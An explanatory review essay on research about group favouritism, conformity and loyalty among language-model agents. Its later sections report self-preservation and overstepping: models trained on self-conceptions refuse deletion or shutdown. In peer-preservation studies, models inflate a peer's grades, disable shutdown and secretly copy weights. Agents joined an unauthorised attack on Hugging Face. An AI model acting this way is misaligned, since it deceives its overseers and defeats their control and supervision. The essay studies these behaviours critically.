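Models followed their own group's wrong majority more often when one participant from the other group gave the right answer, 21.4% of the time on average compared with 16.7% when nobody dissented. The increase was smallest when the outsider was human. In the human experiments that inspired this one, a single dissenter cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

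Most of these effects shrank when the models reasoned before answering. They then switched 6.7% of the time without labels, 8.1% for their own group and 5.6% for the other. These differences were no longer significant. Leading models of late 2026 usually reason, so they probably show weaker effects, although companies often limit reasoning to save money.

### Labels in a longer relationship

AI agents that work together for days will know more about each other than a group label. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) simulated such a relationship with 20 agents in two groups with made-up names, Kappa and Tilon. In each of 500 turns, one agent chose how to act towards another that the program had picked at random. It could offer a compliment, cooperate, propose an alliance, criticise, gossip or stay neutral. Each action raised or lowered a trust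 score between 0 and 1 by a fixed amount.

Lee ran this experiment with six open models. Agents trusted both groups equally when they could not see each other's groups, but with all six models they came to trust their own group more when they could. The difference ranged from 0.014 for OLMo 2 to 0.100 for Qwen3. Agents mostly complimented and cooperated with groupmates a little more often and stayed neutral towards outsiders a little more often, without becoming more hostile. The change was therefore in who received compliments and criticisms, and would not be visible from the total number of each.

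The gap in trust was still growing at turn 500. Trust scores accumulate over turns, so a small constant preference would also produce a growing gap, and the growth doesn't show that the agents were becoming more biased.

Lee interprets the results as an effect of group identity, which in people influences behaviour only when something brings it to mind. However, when the labels are hidden, the agents can't tell who is in their group or keep track of how each group behaves. The experiment shows that visible labels are necessary for the favouritism, but it can't show which of these two uses of the labels matters.

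### Separating the label from the history

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of group labels from that of past exchanges, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Each small society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one peer from its own group and one from the other, and sees a log of what it gave, what it received and who was in which group. Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions, with or without the log and with or without labels.

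Favouritism, F, is the number of points an agent gives to the peer in its own group minus the number it gives to the peer in the other group. Chen compares conditions that differ in only one respect:

label effect = F(labels, no history) − F(no labels, no history)

history effect = F(labels and history) − F(labels, no history)

Chen calls the label effect the "cue effect". The decision has two versions. In the costless version, the agent has to give all ten points away. In the costly version, it may keep any number of them, so giving points away lowers its own total.

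| Model | Costless: label effect | Costless: history effect | Costly: label effect | Costly: history effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.72 | −0.24 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
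| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Labels affect GPT-4.1-mini's choices more than history does in the costless version, and less in the costly version. If the model treats both peers equally when it has neither labels nor a history, the label effect of 6.23 in the costless version means that it gives its groupmate about 8.1 points and the outsider 1.9 as soon as it sees the labels. Ten rounds of history add only 0.42 to this gap, partly because it has little room left to grow. On the same assumption, the labels alone produce a gap of 1.84 points in the costly version, and the history adds 3.77.

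The two effects add up to a gap of 6.65 points in the costless version and 5.61 in the costly one, so after ten rounds the model favours its own group almost as much when giving is costly as when it is free. The versions differ in how much the model favours strangers in its group before any interaction.

In all twelve OpenAI models whose label effect was above 3 in the costless version, the effect was roughly 2 to 7 points smaller in the costly version. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it was less than 1 point smaller. The history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models when giving was costly. It extended to newcomers who carried a group's label but had never played. For GPT-4.1-mini, it added 3.49 points of favouritism between two such newcomers. The agent had no history with either, so it must have been applying what it had learned about the groups.

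Chen concludes that earlier studies found large label effects because favouritism required no sacrifice from the model. This is a fair criticism of the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where agents could not keep any points. But they used GPT-4o-mini, whose modest label effect shrank by less than half when Chen made giving reduce the model's own payoff. Their result may therefore be less of an artefact than the same result from GPT-5.6 Terra would be.

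Favouritism measured in points also depends on how many points an agent gives away. With no history, agents in the costly version kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model, which left fewer to divide unequally. With a history, most models kept at most 2.8. Suppose an agent at first gives its groupmate 2.25 points, gives the outsider nothing and keeps the rest. After ten rounds, it gives the groupmate all ten points and the outsider still gets nothing. This agent would have a label effect of 2.25 and a history effect of 7.75, exactly GPT-5.6 Terra's scores, but history would have made it more generous to its groupmate without making it treat the outsider any worse.

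A follow-up experiment on the wording of the prompt suggests that some of the fall in the label effect also comes from agents having fewer points to give away. When agents could keep points, they kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6. With six points left, that gap means 4.3 for the groupmate and 1.7 for the outsider, although Chen describes the split as almost even. The groupmate's share is 72%, compared with 81% for GPT-4.1-mini when agents couldn't keep points, so the share fell proportionally less than the gap in points.

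The size of the history effect also depends on how the prompt is worded. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect in GPT-4.1-mini from 3.77 points to −0.10. In the nine strongest OpenAI models that show the effect, it stayed above 2 points under all four wordings Chen tried, so the claim about history is much better supported for those models.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points almost evenly regardless of what the prompt showed. Astra gave five points to each peer in 590 of 592 replies. However, Chen's next experiment shows that these newer models are not entirely free of group bias.

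### Agents that watched their group favour the other side

Chen replaced the ten real rounds with invented logs. In one, each group favours itself; in another, everyone splits evenly; and in a third, the agent's own group favours the other group. In a fourth, each group generally favours itself, but the particular groupmate in the decision has always given the agent only 0 to 2 points out of ten, while the outsider has always given it 8 to 10. The table shows favouritism in the costly version with labels hidden. A negative number means that the agent gave more to the outsider.

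| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy groupmate, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favouritism reversed in all 18 models when the agent had watched its group favour the other side. An agent with a fixed preference for its own group should still have favoured it at least slightly. The reversal also makes it unlikely that models are just repeating what they have read about minimal-group experiments, where the standard result is that people favour their own group.

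Astra kept splitting points evenly because its agents opened every game with five points each, so they only ever saw fair behaviour. When given a log in which groups favoured themselves, Astra favoured its own group by 5.61 points, and Sonnet 5.5 did much the same. Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity towards outsiders but mostly didn't copy favouritism towards its own group, which is more reassuring than the reverse.

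A society of fair agents could therefore stay fair until someone adds a few agents that take sides. Chen's averages don't show how many would be enough to change it.

When an individual's record conflicted with the group's, the 11 stronger OpenAI models relied on the individual's record and gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy groupmate. The four smallest, including GPT-4.1-mini, still favoured the groupmate. Showing the group labels shifted some mid-sized models towards the groupmate. GPT-4.1 went from favouring the outsider by 1.62 points to favouring the groupmate by about 0.5 points.

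According to Chen, agents conform to the behaviour they have observed, use group labels to extend it to strangers, and make exceptions for individuals whose record they can follow. Reciprocity is another possible explanation. If an agent's group favours the other side, its groupmates have presumably been stingy to the agent as well, and it may simply be stingy in return.

Another of Chen's logs contained only the agent's own past choices, in which it had favoured its group, and nothing that anyone had given the agent. GPT-4.1-mini still favoured its groupmate by 5.07 points, and most other models gave similar results. These models could not have been repaying anyone or conforming to a group, since the log showed only their own behaviour. They may instead have been continuing the pattern in the log. Astra fits Chen's explanation best, with favouritism of 0.23 points when it saw only its own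 choices and 4.96 when it saw only everyone else's.

Chen also found that agents kept favouring their group after the labels were removed, but only because they recognised individual peers. When the peers had new names and no labels, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. When the labels were visible, new names made almost no difference in 11 of them. So agents can apply a group's record to a peer they don't recognise, as long as a label shows which group the peer belongs to.

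### Model-family labels and cooperation

Labels can divide agents even when they all share a goal. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma et al., 2026) places 9 to 25 agents from up to five open model families, such as Gemma and Qwen, in games that the whole group wins or loses together. In one game, the agents elect a leader. Each round, every agent votes and sends its vote and a short message to two others, and the group wins if one candidate gets at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In another, the agents vote to remove each other until only a few are left. An agent gains nothing if the winner or the survivors come from its own family.

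The researchers sorted agents into clusters by how often they adopted each other's votes, then scored how well the clusters matched the model families. A score of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 is a perfect match. With three agents from each of three families, the score in the election game was 0.08 when agents could not see which family the others belonged to and 0.53 when they could.

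The researchers then shuffled the labels, so that a Gemma model might appear as Qwen and be told that it was Qwen. The clusters matched the false labels (0.35) much better than the real families (0.10). The models also split into groups when the labels were colour names instead of family names. The split therefore can't come from models recognising their own family's writing style, or from what they learned about the reputations of particular companies. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it, but the difference was too small to explain the clusters.

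Across the cooperative games, groups that could see the labels used 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Agents also discussed difficult science questions and submitted the answer of the leader they elected. Groups with visible labels were right about 10% less often than groups without them.

The agents may have voted for family members because they had no other way to tell the candidates apart, not because they cared about their families. "Vote for one of us" is an obvious rule for an agent that has to vote for someone, but it leads each family to vote for a different candidate. If so, a visible label that marked out a single candidate, such as "seat 1", should speed up the election, because every agent could use it to make the same choice.

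Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents and showing them only to the software that coordinates the group. Unlike Chen, they did not separate the effects of labels from those of history, because their agents saw both throughout each game.

### Models that refuse to divide the points

Some models decline to take part in minimal-group tasks. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave one to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and counted how often it replied that it could not comply. The groups were either the classic ones, admirers of Klee and admirers of Kandinsky, or invented ones assigned by a coin toss. The prompt either named the psychology experiment or presented the task as routine.

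| Groups | Routine task | Named experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | 14.4% | 23.8% |
| Invented groups | 19.4% | 10.0% |

Adding one sentence describing a personality to the prompt cut refusals to between 0% and 4.4%. Warm, cooperative personalities and sceptical, independent ones had similar effects. Wang and colleagues gave every agent a personality, which may have made their agents unusually willing to take part.

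Refusals also make the remaining answers harder to interpret. When Bose named the experiment and used the Klee and Kandinsky groups without a personality, the replies that divided the points favoured the model's own group by a bit over 20% of the total. Another 23.8% of replies were refusals. If those would have been even splits, the average across all replies would be about 17%. If they would have given everything to the model's own group, it would be about 41%. We can't tell from the remaining replies which figure is closer.

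Bose's software at first classed these refusals as formatting errors because it did not recognise the curly apostrophes in their apologies. Other studies that discard unusable replies could have missed refusals in the same way.

Bose also found evidence that models sometimes act out an experiment they have been told about. In a conformity test based on judging the length of lines, gpt-oss-120B never followed a wrong majority when the task seemed routine. When the prompt named the famous experiment behind the test, the model followed the wrong majority 83.3% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either case.

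This kind of acting could inflate label effects. Chen found that in the version where the decider had nothing at stake, about 54 to 58% of replies gave all ten points to one peer. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut this to 25%. That sentence may make the prompt sound like an experiment, or may just invite the model to play along.

### Group identity and observed behaviour

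The group-identity explanation is that a label leads a model to treat a group as its own and therefore favour it. Chen's alternative is that models do what they have seen done. The scripted logs are strong evidence against a fixed attachment to the group, but they don't rule out identity, because identity and conformity often go together in people. Someone who grew up in a town proud of its hospitality may put strangers first because they identify with the town.

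The two explanations differ on whether a model copies its own group more readily than other groups, and results from Soffer and colleagues suggest that it does. Their models had no history with anyone, yet models in Group Blue followed a wrong answer from Group Blue 16.4% of the time and one from Group Green only 4.2% of the time. Observed behaviour alone can't explain this gap, because the answers were the same in both cases. With reasoning, the gap narrowed to 8.0% versus 4.8%.

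So conformity seems to explain most of what agents do once they have a history, but labels still affect whom they conform to. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agents identify with a group. Soffer and colleagues think models most likely learned to respond to labels this way from human text, as they learned to write more warmly about "us".

Models face no penalty for wrong answers in that experiment, so the effect could shrink when something is at stake, as Chen's label effects did. A fairer test would use Chen's version with stakes and show models a log in which the Blue group splits evenly and the Gold group favours itself. Blue agents should then share evenly and Gold agents should favour Gold if models follow their own group, but both should behave alike if models only continue patterns.

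Chen's later experiments fit either explanation. Two groupmates mistreated an agent for five rounds while the rest of the group went along with it. The agent's favouritism towards its group recovered more when the rest of the group then publicly reprimanded the culprits than when the culprits apologised or the points were returned. For GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism was later 9.3 points after a reprimand, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 when nobody did anything. An agent should respond to such a reprimand whether it follows its group's norms or wants to belong. Contrary to one prediction, agents did not become more generous to their group after a member won a prize and shared it with everyone.

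The evidence for group identity is weaker when agents change groups. Chen moved agents to a new group and had them divide points between two strangers, one labelled with the old group and one with the new. In 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agents favoured the stranger with the new label, and for GPT-5.6 Terra the gap was 9.8 points out of ten. Yet when Chen asked which group they preferred, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini named the old one 79 to 89% of the time, even though they gave more points to the stranger with the new label.

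## Group membership and loyalty

It is hard to call an agent loyal to either group if it says it prefers its old group but gives its points to the new one. If loyalty is defined as a stable disposition to advance a party's interests, even when this requires sacrifice, there are three tests for it: the disposition must persist across contexts, favour one party in particular, and hold when acting on it requires sacrifice.

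Philosophers use similar tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Loyalty*, conduct is arguably a better test of loyalty than strength of feeling, especially whether someone sticks with a person or group when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The entry also discusses the legal scholar George Fletcher's test, in which a competitor "appears and beckons" and the loyal person refuses to follow. It objects that loyalty doesn't always involve a competitor, since a friend who gets up at 2 a.m. to fetch you when your car has broken down is also loyal.

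The philosophical concept of loyalty requires more than the definition above, namely valuing a relationship for its own sake. People usually come to see such a relationship as "mine" or "ours". Fletcher says that a dog distracted by a burglar's steak has not betrayed its owner, because the dog was just inadequately trained. Perhaps language models can't betray anyone in this sense either, but their failures can still cause harm, so a definition in terms of behaviour is enough for safety purposes.

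### Four things that can look like loyalty

Membership is easy to distinguish from loyalty, because a spy who betrays her country is still a citizen of it. Loyalty is harder to distinguish from a general objection to sabotage. A model that refuses to help sabotage the company that built it may be protecting that company, or it may refuse to sabotage any company. Asking it to help sabotage a rival in the same way would show which.

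Favouritism and loyalty differ mainly in how strong a reason it takes to override them. Suppose a model recommends its developer's product whenever that product and a rival are equally good. The user loses nothing by following the recommendation. If the model still recommends it when the rival is slightly better, the user ends up with a slightly worse product. There is no sharp point at which favouritism becomes loyalty, but researchers can measure how much worse the developer's product has to get before the model stops recommending it.

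Obedience is harder to tell apart from loyalty, since following a principal's instructions usually serves the principal's interests. But if a tired house buyer tells an agent to accept any price, an obedient agent does so, while a loyal one might first point out that the seller seems desperate.

Engineers already use "loyalty" for something between the two. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, train agents to protect a principal's private information and to resist manipulation by the other side. They score the first skill as

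R = U − 0.5L

where U is progress on the task, from 0 to 1, and L is the share of the private information that an opponent could recover, weighted by how damaging each item is. Say a buyer's agent has to protect a maximum price (weight 3) and a moving date (weight 2). If it makes full progress but gives away the price, L is 3/5 and R is 0.7. An agent that refuses to discuss anything leaks nothing but achieves nothing, so it scores 0. This separates loyalty from blanket refusal, and also from ordinary helpfulness, since a frank answer to the seller's question about the budget would be helpful to the seller. GPT-5.5 gave away a user's budget in one rental negotiation.

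An agent trained like this would protect the seller's secrets just as well if the seller later hired it. It is loyal to whoever holds the role of principal, much as a lawyer is loyal to a client, and most customers would want this.

Role-play can pass all three tests for a while. A model playing a knight will refuse a bribe to betray the king, but it drops the role when the user asks for something unrelated, such as a recipe. An OpenClaw agent is a harder case if its SOUL.md file describes it as serving one company above all others. The agent loads the file every time it starts, so the role persists, and its behaviour could pass every test until someone edits the file. Anyone dealing with the agent should treat it as loyal to that company, even though the loyalty comes from the file rather than the model.

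### When another group beckons

Chen ran a test similar to Fletcher's on groups of agents. After ten rounds of sharing points, Chen offered agents in three groups with unequal wealth a free move to another group, with their own wealth kept. Chen made 2,304 of these offers. Agents on eight of the 15 OpenAI models accepted none, and agents on six others accepted at most 10%. Even poor agents rarely moved to a richer group.

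An invitation from the richest other group had more effect on some models. GPT-4o-mini agents always accepted it, and GPT-4o agents accepted it 93% of the time. But agents on six of the stronger models accepted at most 3% of the time, and Claude agents at most 2%.

Staying in their group is weak evidence of the agents' loyalty, because it was also the default. When Chen made agents give up three points out of ten to leave, almost none left in normal conditions. After members of their own group had mistreated them, 92 to 100% of agents left on 14 of the 15 models. This doesn't necessarily show disloyalty, since a group can forfeit loyalty by behaving badly enough.

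The agents' behavior was more telling when another group attacked theirs and they could join a neutral third group. GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra agents never said they would leave, yet all of them paid to do so, and most agents that left joined the neutral group. Chen's summary is that the agents professed loyalty but left. Loyalty typically requires standing by a group under attack, which these agents would not do.

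### Training a model on what "I" refers to

Chen's groups had arbitrary names and lasted only a few rounds. A group might matter more if it were part of what the model takes itself to be. Hao and Ho tested this in October 2026 in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, by training five self-conceptions into open-weight models:

- **Weights:** "I" am this exact set of trained numbers, and I end when no copy of them exists.
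- **Instance:** "I" am this running process, and I end when it ends.
- **Family:** "I" am the whole series of models, including past versions and successors, and I end when none are left.
- **Goal:** "I" am the objective I pursue, and I end when no system pursues it.
- **Preferences:** "I" am my stable preferences, and I end when nothing has them.

The five models were gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. Each trained version learned from 1,200 dialogues in which a user asks about the model's identity and the model describes it. Claude Opus 5 checked that no dialogue expressed or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement, or claimed consciousness. The dialogues therefore taught the models about their identity without teaching them to protect it.

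Hao and Ho then told each model that a maintainer wanted to end one of these things, for example by replacing the weights and deleting every copy of the old ones. They added that performance would not suffer and left the decision to the model. The table shows the published change, in percentage points, in how often models refused to end the thing they identified with. The other columns are averages of the paper's results for individual models.

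| Self-conception | Published change | Original models refused | Trained version refused | Other four trained versions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Instance | +52 | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Family | +27 | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | +8 | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | +24 | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Hao and Ho describe the published figures as changes from the original models, but the results for individual models don't match that description. Compared with the original models, refusals rose by roughly 18 points for weights, 32 for instance and 43 for family. Refusals stayed the same for goals and fell by 6 points for preferences, which the original models already refused to change almost every time. The published figures are much closer to the gap between each trained version and the other four.

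The main conclusion still holds for weights, instance and family. Models became more protective of what they had learned to identify with and more willing to give up other things. The four versions that didn't identify with their weights refused to lose them only 24% of the time on average, less than half as often as the original models. The result for goals is much weaker. Models that identified with their running process refused a change of goal more often (85%) than models that identified with the goal itself (69%).

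### Copies, substitutes and successors

All of these self-conceptions except the running process allow a model to exist in several places at once. Hao and Ho asked each model whether an identical deployment elsewhere was itself. They also asked it to approve a plan to delete its deployment and hand its work to a substitute, either an identical model or one from an unrelated series.

| Self-conception | Identical copy "is me" | Accepts identical substitute | Accepts unrelated substitute |
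|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Models that identified with something copyable mostly accepted deletion as long as a copy survived, while those that identified with one running process rejected both substitutes because the process would end either way.

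On average, training also made models more willing to approve an extra copy of themselves that served no purpose. Their approval rate rose from 15% to between 42% and 53% for the four copyable self-conceptions, and to 24% for the instance self-conception. Gemma, however, became less willing. The original model approved such copies 69% of the time, and none of its trained versions did so more than 12% of the time.

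In the successor experiment, the operator asked the model to build its own replacement and let it choose the configuration. The model could train the successor to see itself as the model's continuation, or as a separate individual that followed either the operator or the model first. The original models chose the operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family chose continuation 48% of the time, the operator 43% and themselves 8%. Models that identified with their goals or preferences gave similar answers, while those that identified with their weights or instance still chose the operator about 85% of the time.

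When trained models could increase the share of one self-conception in the successor's training data, they also chose their own in 67 to 88% of answers.

Hao and Ho conclude that models reproduce themselves against the operator's instruction, but the published prompt contains no such instruction. The model is told "You are deciding how the successor is configured", so a model that chose continuation did not disobey anyone. On another question, the family versions of three models nearly always built their successor within their own series (89 to 100% of answers), but they also usually kept an unrelated model's successor within that model's series (61 to 97%). Some of what looks like self-interest may therefore be a general preference for continuity.

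### Why "family" is the closest to a trained "us"

Of the five self-conceptions, only Family refers to a group with members. Models trained on it behaved a little like people who put a group before themselves. They rarely refused to let their own weights be deleted (5% of the time) or their own process be ended (3%), but they usually refused to end the whole series (82%). When asked about the identical copy, they often answered that both deployments belonged to one lineage. Hao and Ho counted these answers as "no".

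Even so, the dialogues taught these models that the lineage is one self. That makes it a large "I" rather than an "us", whose members are separate and can disagree or let each other down. Humans who say "we" about their family don't usually think a cousin's survival makes their own death unimportant.

The experiment also didn't test how family-trained models treat other members of the family, for instance whether they give those members more points or cover up their mistakes. Refusing had no downside for the models, because the operator had let them decide. The results were single answers to forced choices, from models trained once each, and the original gpt-oss usually declined to answer (it gave a decision in 9 of 64 replies about its weights). The experiment shows that self-conception can change what a model says it would protect, but it doesn't show loyalty.

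### Changing who the model thinks it is

Telling a model that it has a different identity can also reverse which company it favours. For *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names after each. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o gave nearly all the pleasant words to GPT and the unpleasant ones to its rivals. The preference disappeared when they used OpenAI's developer interface, where GPT-4o was not told which model it was.

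The researchers then added one line to the system prompt, giving the model either its real identity or a rival's. The table shows how often models paired words in favour of their own developer; 50% means no preference.

| Model and comparison | Told its real identity | Told it was the rival model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
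| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google over Anthropic | 74% | 13% |

The models even favoured a made-up company when the prompt identified them as that company's made-up model. Chief executives were a partial exception. Gemini strongly favoured Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whichever model it identified as, and GPT-4o preferred Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman even when it identified as ChatGPT.

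The bias extended to advice. In one scenario, a job candidate's profile praised one model and was dismissive of another. GPT-4o rated the candidate who praised ChatGPT 5.17 out of 7 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When its supposed identity was Gemini, the ratings were 5.05 and 5.12. Across this and two other scenarios, about software and a medical chatbot, models significantly favoured the option that matched their supposed identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. Most of the differences were under a quarter of a point.

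Lehr and colleagues argue that neither priming nor role-play explains this bias. Telling models "You are not ChatGPT" mentioned the name but did not make them favour it, which is convincing evidence against priming. Telling them to be neutral barely reduced the bias, but this is weaker evidence against role-play, because a model playing ChatGPT could easily be playing one that considers itself neutral.

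Either way, this favouritism is poor evidence of loyalty to a developer. If GPT-4o were loyal to OpenAI, it should still favour OpenAI after someone tells it that it is Gemini. The favouritism could still matter in practice. Companies usually tell their chatbots who they are, so it may look stable to users even though one line of text could reverse it.

### Helping one's own family

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, November 2026) looked for favouritism in more realistic work. The study placed five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings with another agent and measured how often each model comforted, helped or protected that agent. In one setting, a colleague can't run any jobs unless the model gives up some of its own places in a queue.

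Claude and Gemini did more for agents from their own family, while Grok did less for other Groks. The gaps averaged at most 13 points across settings. Claude's bias appeared in five of the seven settings but didn't replicate in one of those five.

In a resource-sharing setting, the team varied the peer's label and the actual model separately. Claude gave resources 51% of the time to a GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time to an Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. It usually said that it shared with supposed Claudes because sharing was efficient, and that it refused others to focus on its own task.

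Following a false label doesn't count against loyalty the way following a false identity does. Loyalty to his own side may lead a soldier to help an enemy disguised in its uniform. The result doesn't establish loyalty either, because Cassel and colleagues don't know what causes the bias. They suggest that a model may simply have more reason to trust an agent that thinks like itself.

In another experiment, Claude could interrupt a hostile conversation between two agents, but only by leaving other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when fewer than three would go unreviewed, and less often as the number rose towards 200. Combining the two experiments would give a useful measure of partiality. If Claude would leave 40 conversations unreviewed to protect a Claude but only 10 to protect a GPT, the extra 30 would roughly measure how much it lets other parties lose out to favour its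 own family.

### Protecting a peer from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) provides the most striking evidence that models will make sacrifices for each other. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.2, and three Chinese models: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Each model had to evaluate another agent or manage the files that contained that agent's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown, which nobody asked the model to prevent.

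All eight models sometimes protected a peer model. They gave the peer better marks than it deserved, interfered with the shutdown process, behaved differently when they thought nobody was watching, or moved the peer's weights to safety. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal.

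The models learned about their relationship with the peer from a company file, the prompt or a stored memory. A good peer had a history of cooperation and a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one scored 5.2 and a bad one 2.1. Models protected good peers more than bad ones, but they protected bad ones to some extent.

A peer's presence also made models more protective of themselves. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer present and 1% without one. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports larger increases in a separate experiment, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash.

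Peer-preservation clearly passes the test of sacrifice, since the models gave up the task they had been given. But they also protected uncooperative peers, which suggests that this behavior isn't very selective, and an experiment with human colleagues shows this more clearly.

### Solidarity and its rivals

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated Potter and colleagues' main experiments with five of the eight models. It confirmed that models protect peers and usually protect good peers more, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own setup, their results also differed from the published ones.

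The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. Across four models, protection of humans and AI peers did not differ significantly. If models acted out of solidarity with other AI systems, they should protect AI peers more than humans, so this result is good evidence against such solidarity, although the test could have missed small differences. Solidarity with colleagues could still explain the protection, since the model had worked with both the human and the AI before. To rule that out, researchers would need to include a human and an AI that the model had never worked with.

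Overgeneralised harm avoidance fits these results better. Developers train models not to hurt people, but Soffer and colleagues observe that developers say much less about how models should treat other agents. A model could easily extend a rule against harming others to cover an agent about to be shut down. This would explain why models also protect humans and bad peers, and why Claude Haiku objected on ethical grounds. It explains less well why other models hid what they were doing. Kahn notes that Anthropic says in its constitution that it will try to preserve the weights of retired models. This might also have given Claude the idea that deletion is bad.

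The models could also have been imitating stories. The fictional company in the experiment was called OpenBrain, the name of the leading AI developer in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI systems that escape human control. Many stories are also about workers who cover for a colleague, so imitation could explain the result for human employees too. A version about an accounting firm retiring an old payroll program would give models fewer cues to imitate stories about AI.

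Finally, the behaviour could partly be an artefact of the test. Kahn describes earlier work from Google DeepMind, which found that models rarely schemed to save themselves once prompts stopped stressing the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the original peer-preservation research, told Kahn that its prompts contained no such language, so that objection does not apply. But the experiment also gives models a detailed record of their friendship with the agent they have to grade. The record is irrelevant to the grade, but a model may treat its inclusion as a sign that it should affect the grade. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more and GPT-5.2 protect them less, so one explanation may not fit all models. One reader of the replication objected that the results were hard to interpret without the transcripts.

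The most plausible explanation seems to be harm avoidance, strengthened by a tendency to reciprocate a colleague's cooperation. The behaviour would still be a problem for anyone relying on one model to supervise another.

In 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Cassel and colleagues, the research organisation METR investigated and found that the agents joined from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some risked their own task scores to test techniques that would benefit the others. This looks more like group loyalty than any laboratory result does, but commentators disagree about whether it was altruism, a strategic commitment or a habit from training in groups. Cassel and colleagues add that the agents may have regarded the whole swarm as one self, in which case helping each other would not count as loyalty.

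### From "we" to loyalty, step by step

Suppose an agent writes "we agents", and someone concludes that it is loyal to AI agents. The argument needs at least six premises.

| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. The "we" refers to a group that includes the model. | True of "we agents", but not of "our ancestors" or a "we" written for a client. |
| 2. The group is part of the model's self-conception, and not just of a role or a stock phrase. | Hao and Ho show that training can bring this about. There is no good evidence that an ordinary model's "we" indicates it. |
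| 3. The model favours members of the group because they are members. | Good evidence that labels cause favouritism, but much less that self-conception does. |
| 4. It still does so at a cost. | Some evidence, from Chen's point-sharing games and from Claude's sharing of resources with its own family. |
| 5. It stays with the same party when the prompt, the history or the incentives change. | Mostly evidence against. Favouritism reversed in Lehr and colleagues' experiments and in Chen's. |
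| 6. This preference drives what the model does in real work. | Uncertain. The Hugging Face agents helped each other at a cost, but the cause is disputed. |

The sixth premise is easy to overlook. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can't strategically pursue misaligned goals unless its preferences influence its behaviour. A model might say that it would save its family's weights but still delete them when cleaning up a server.

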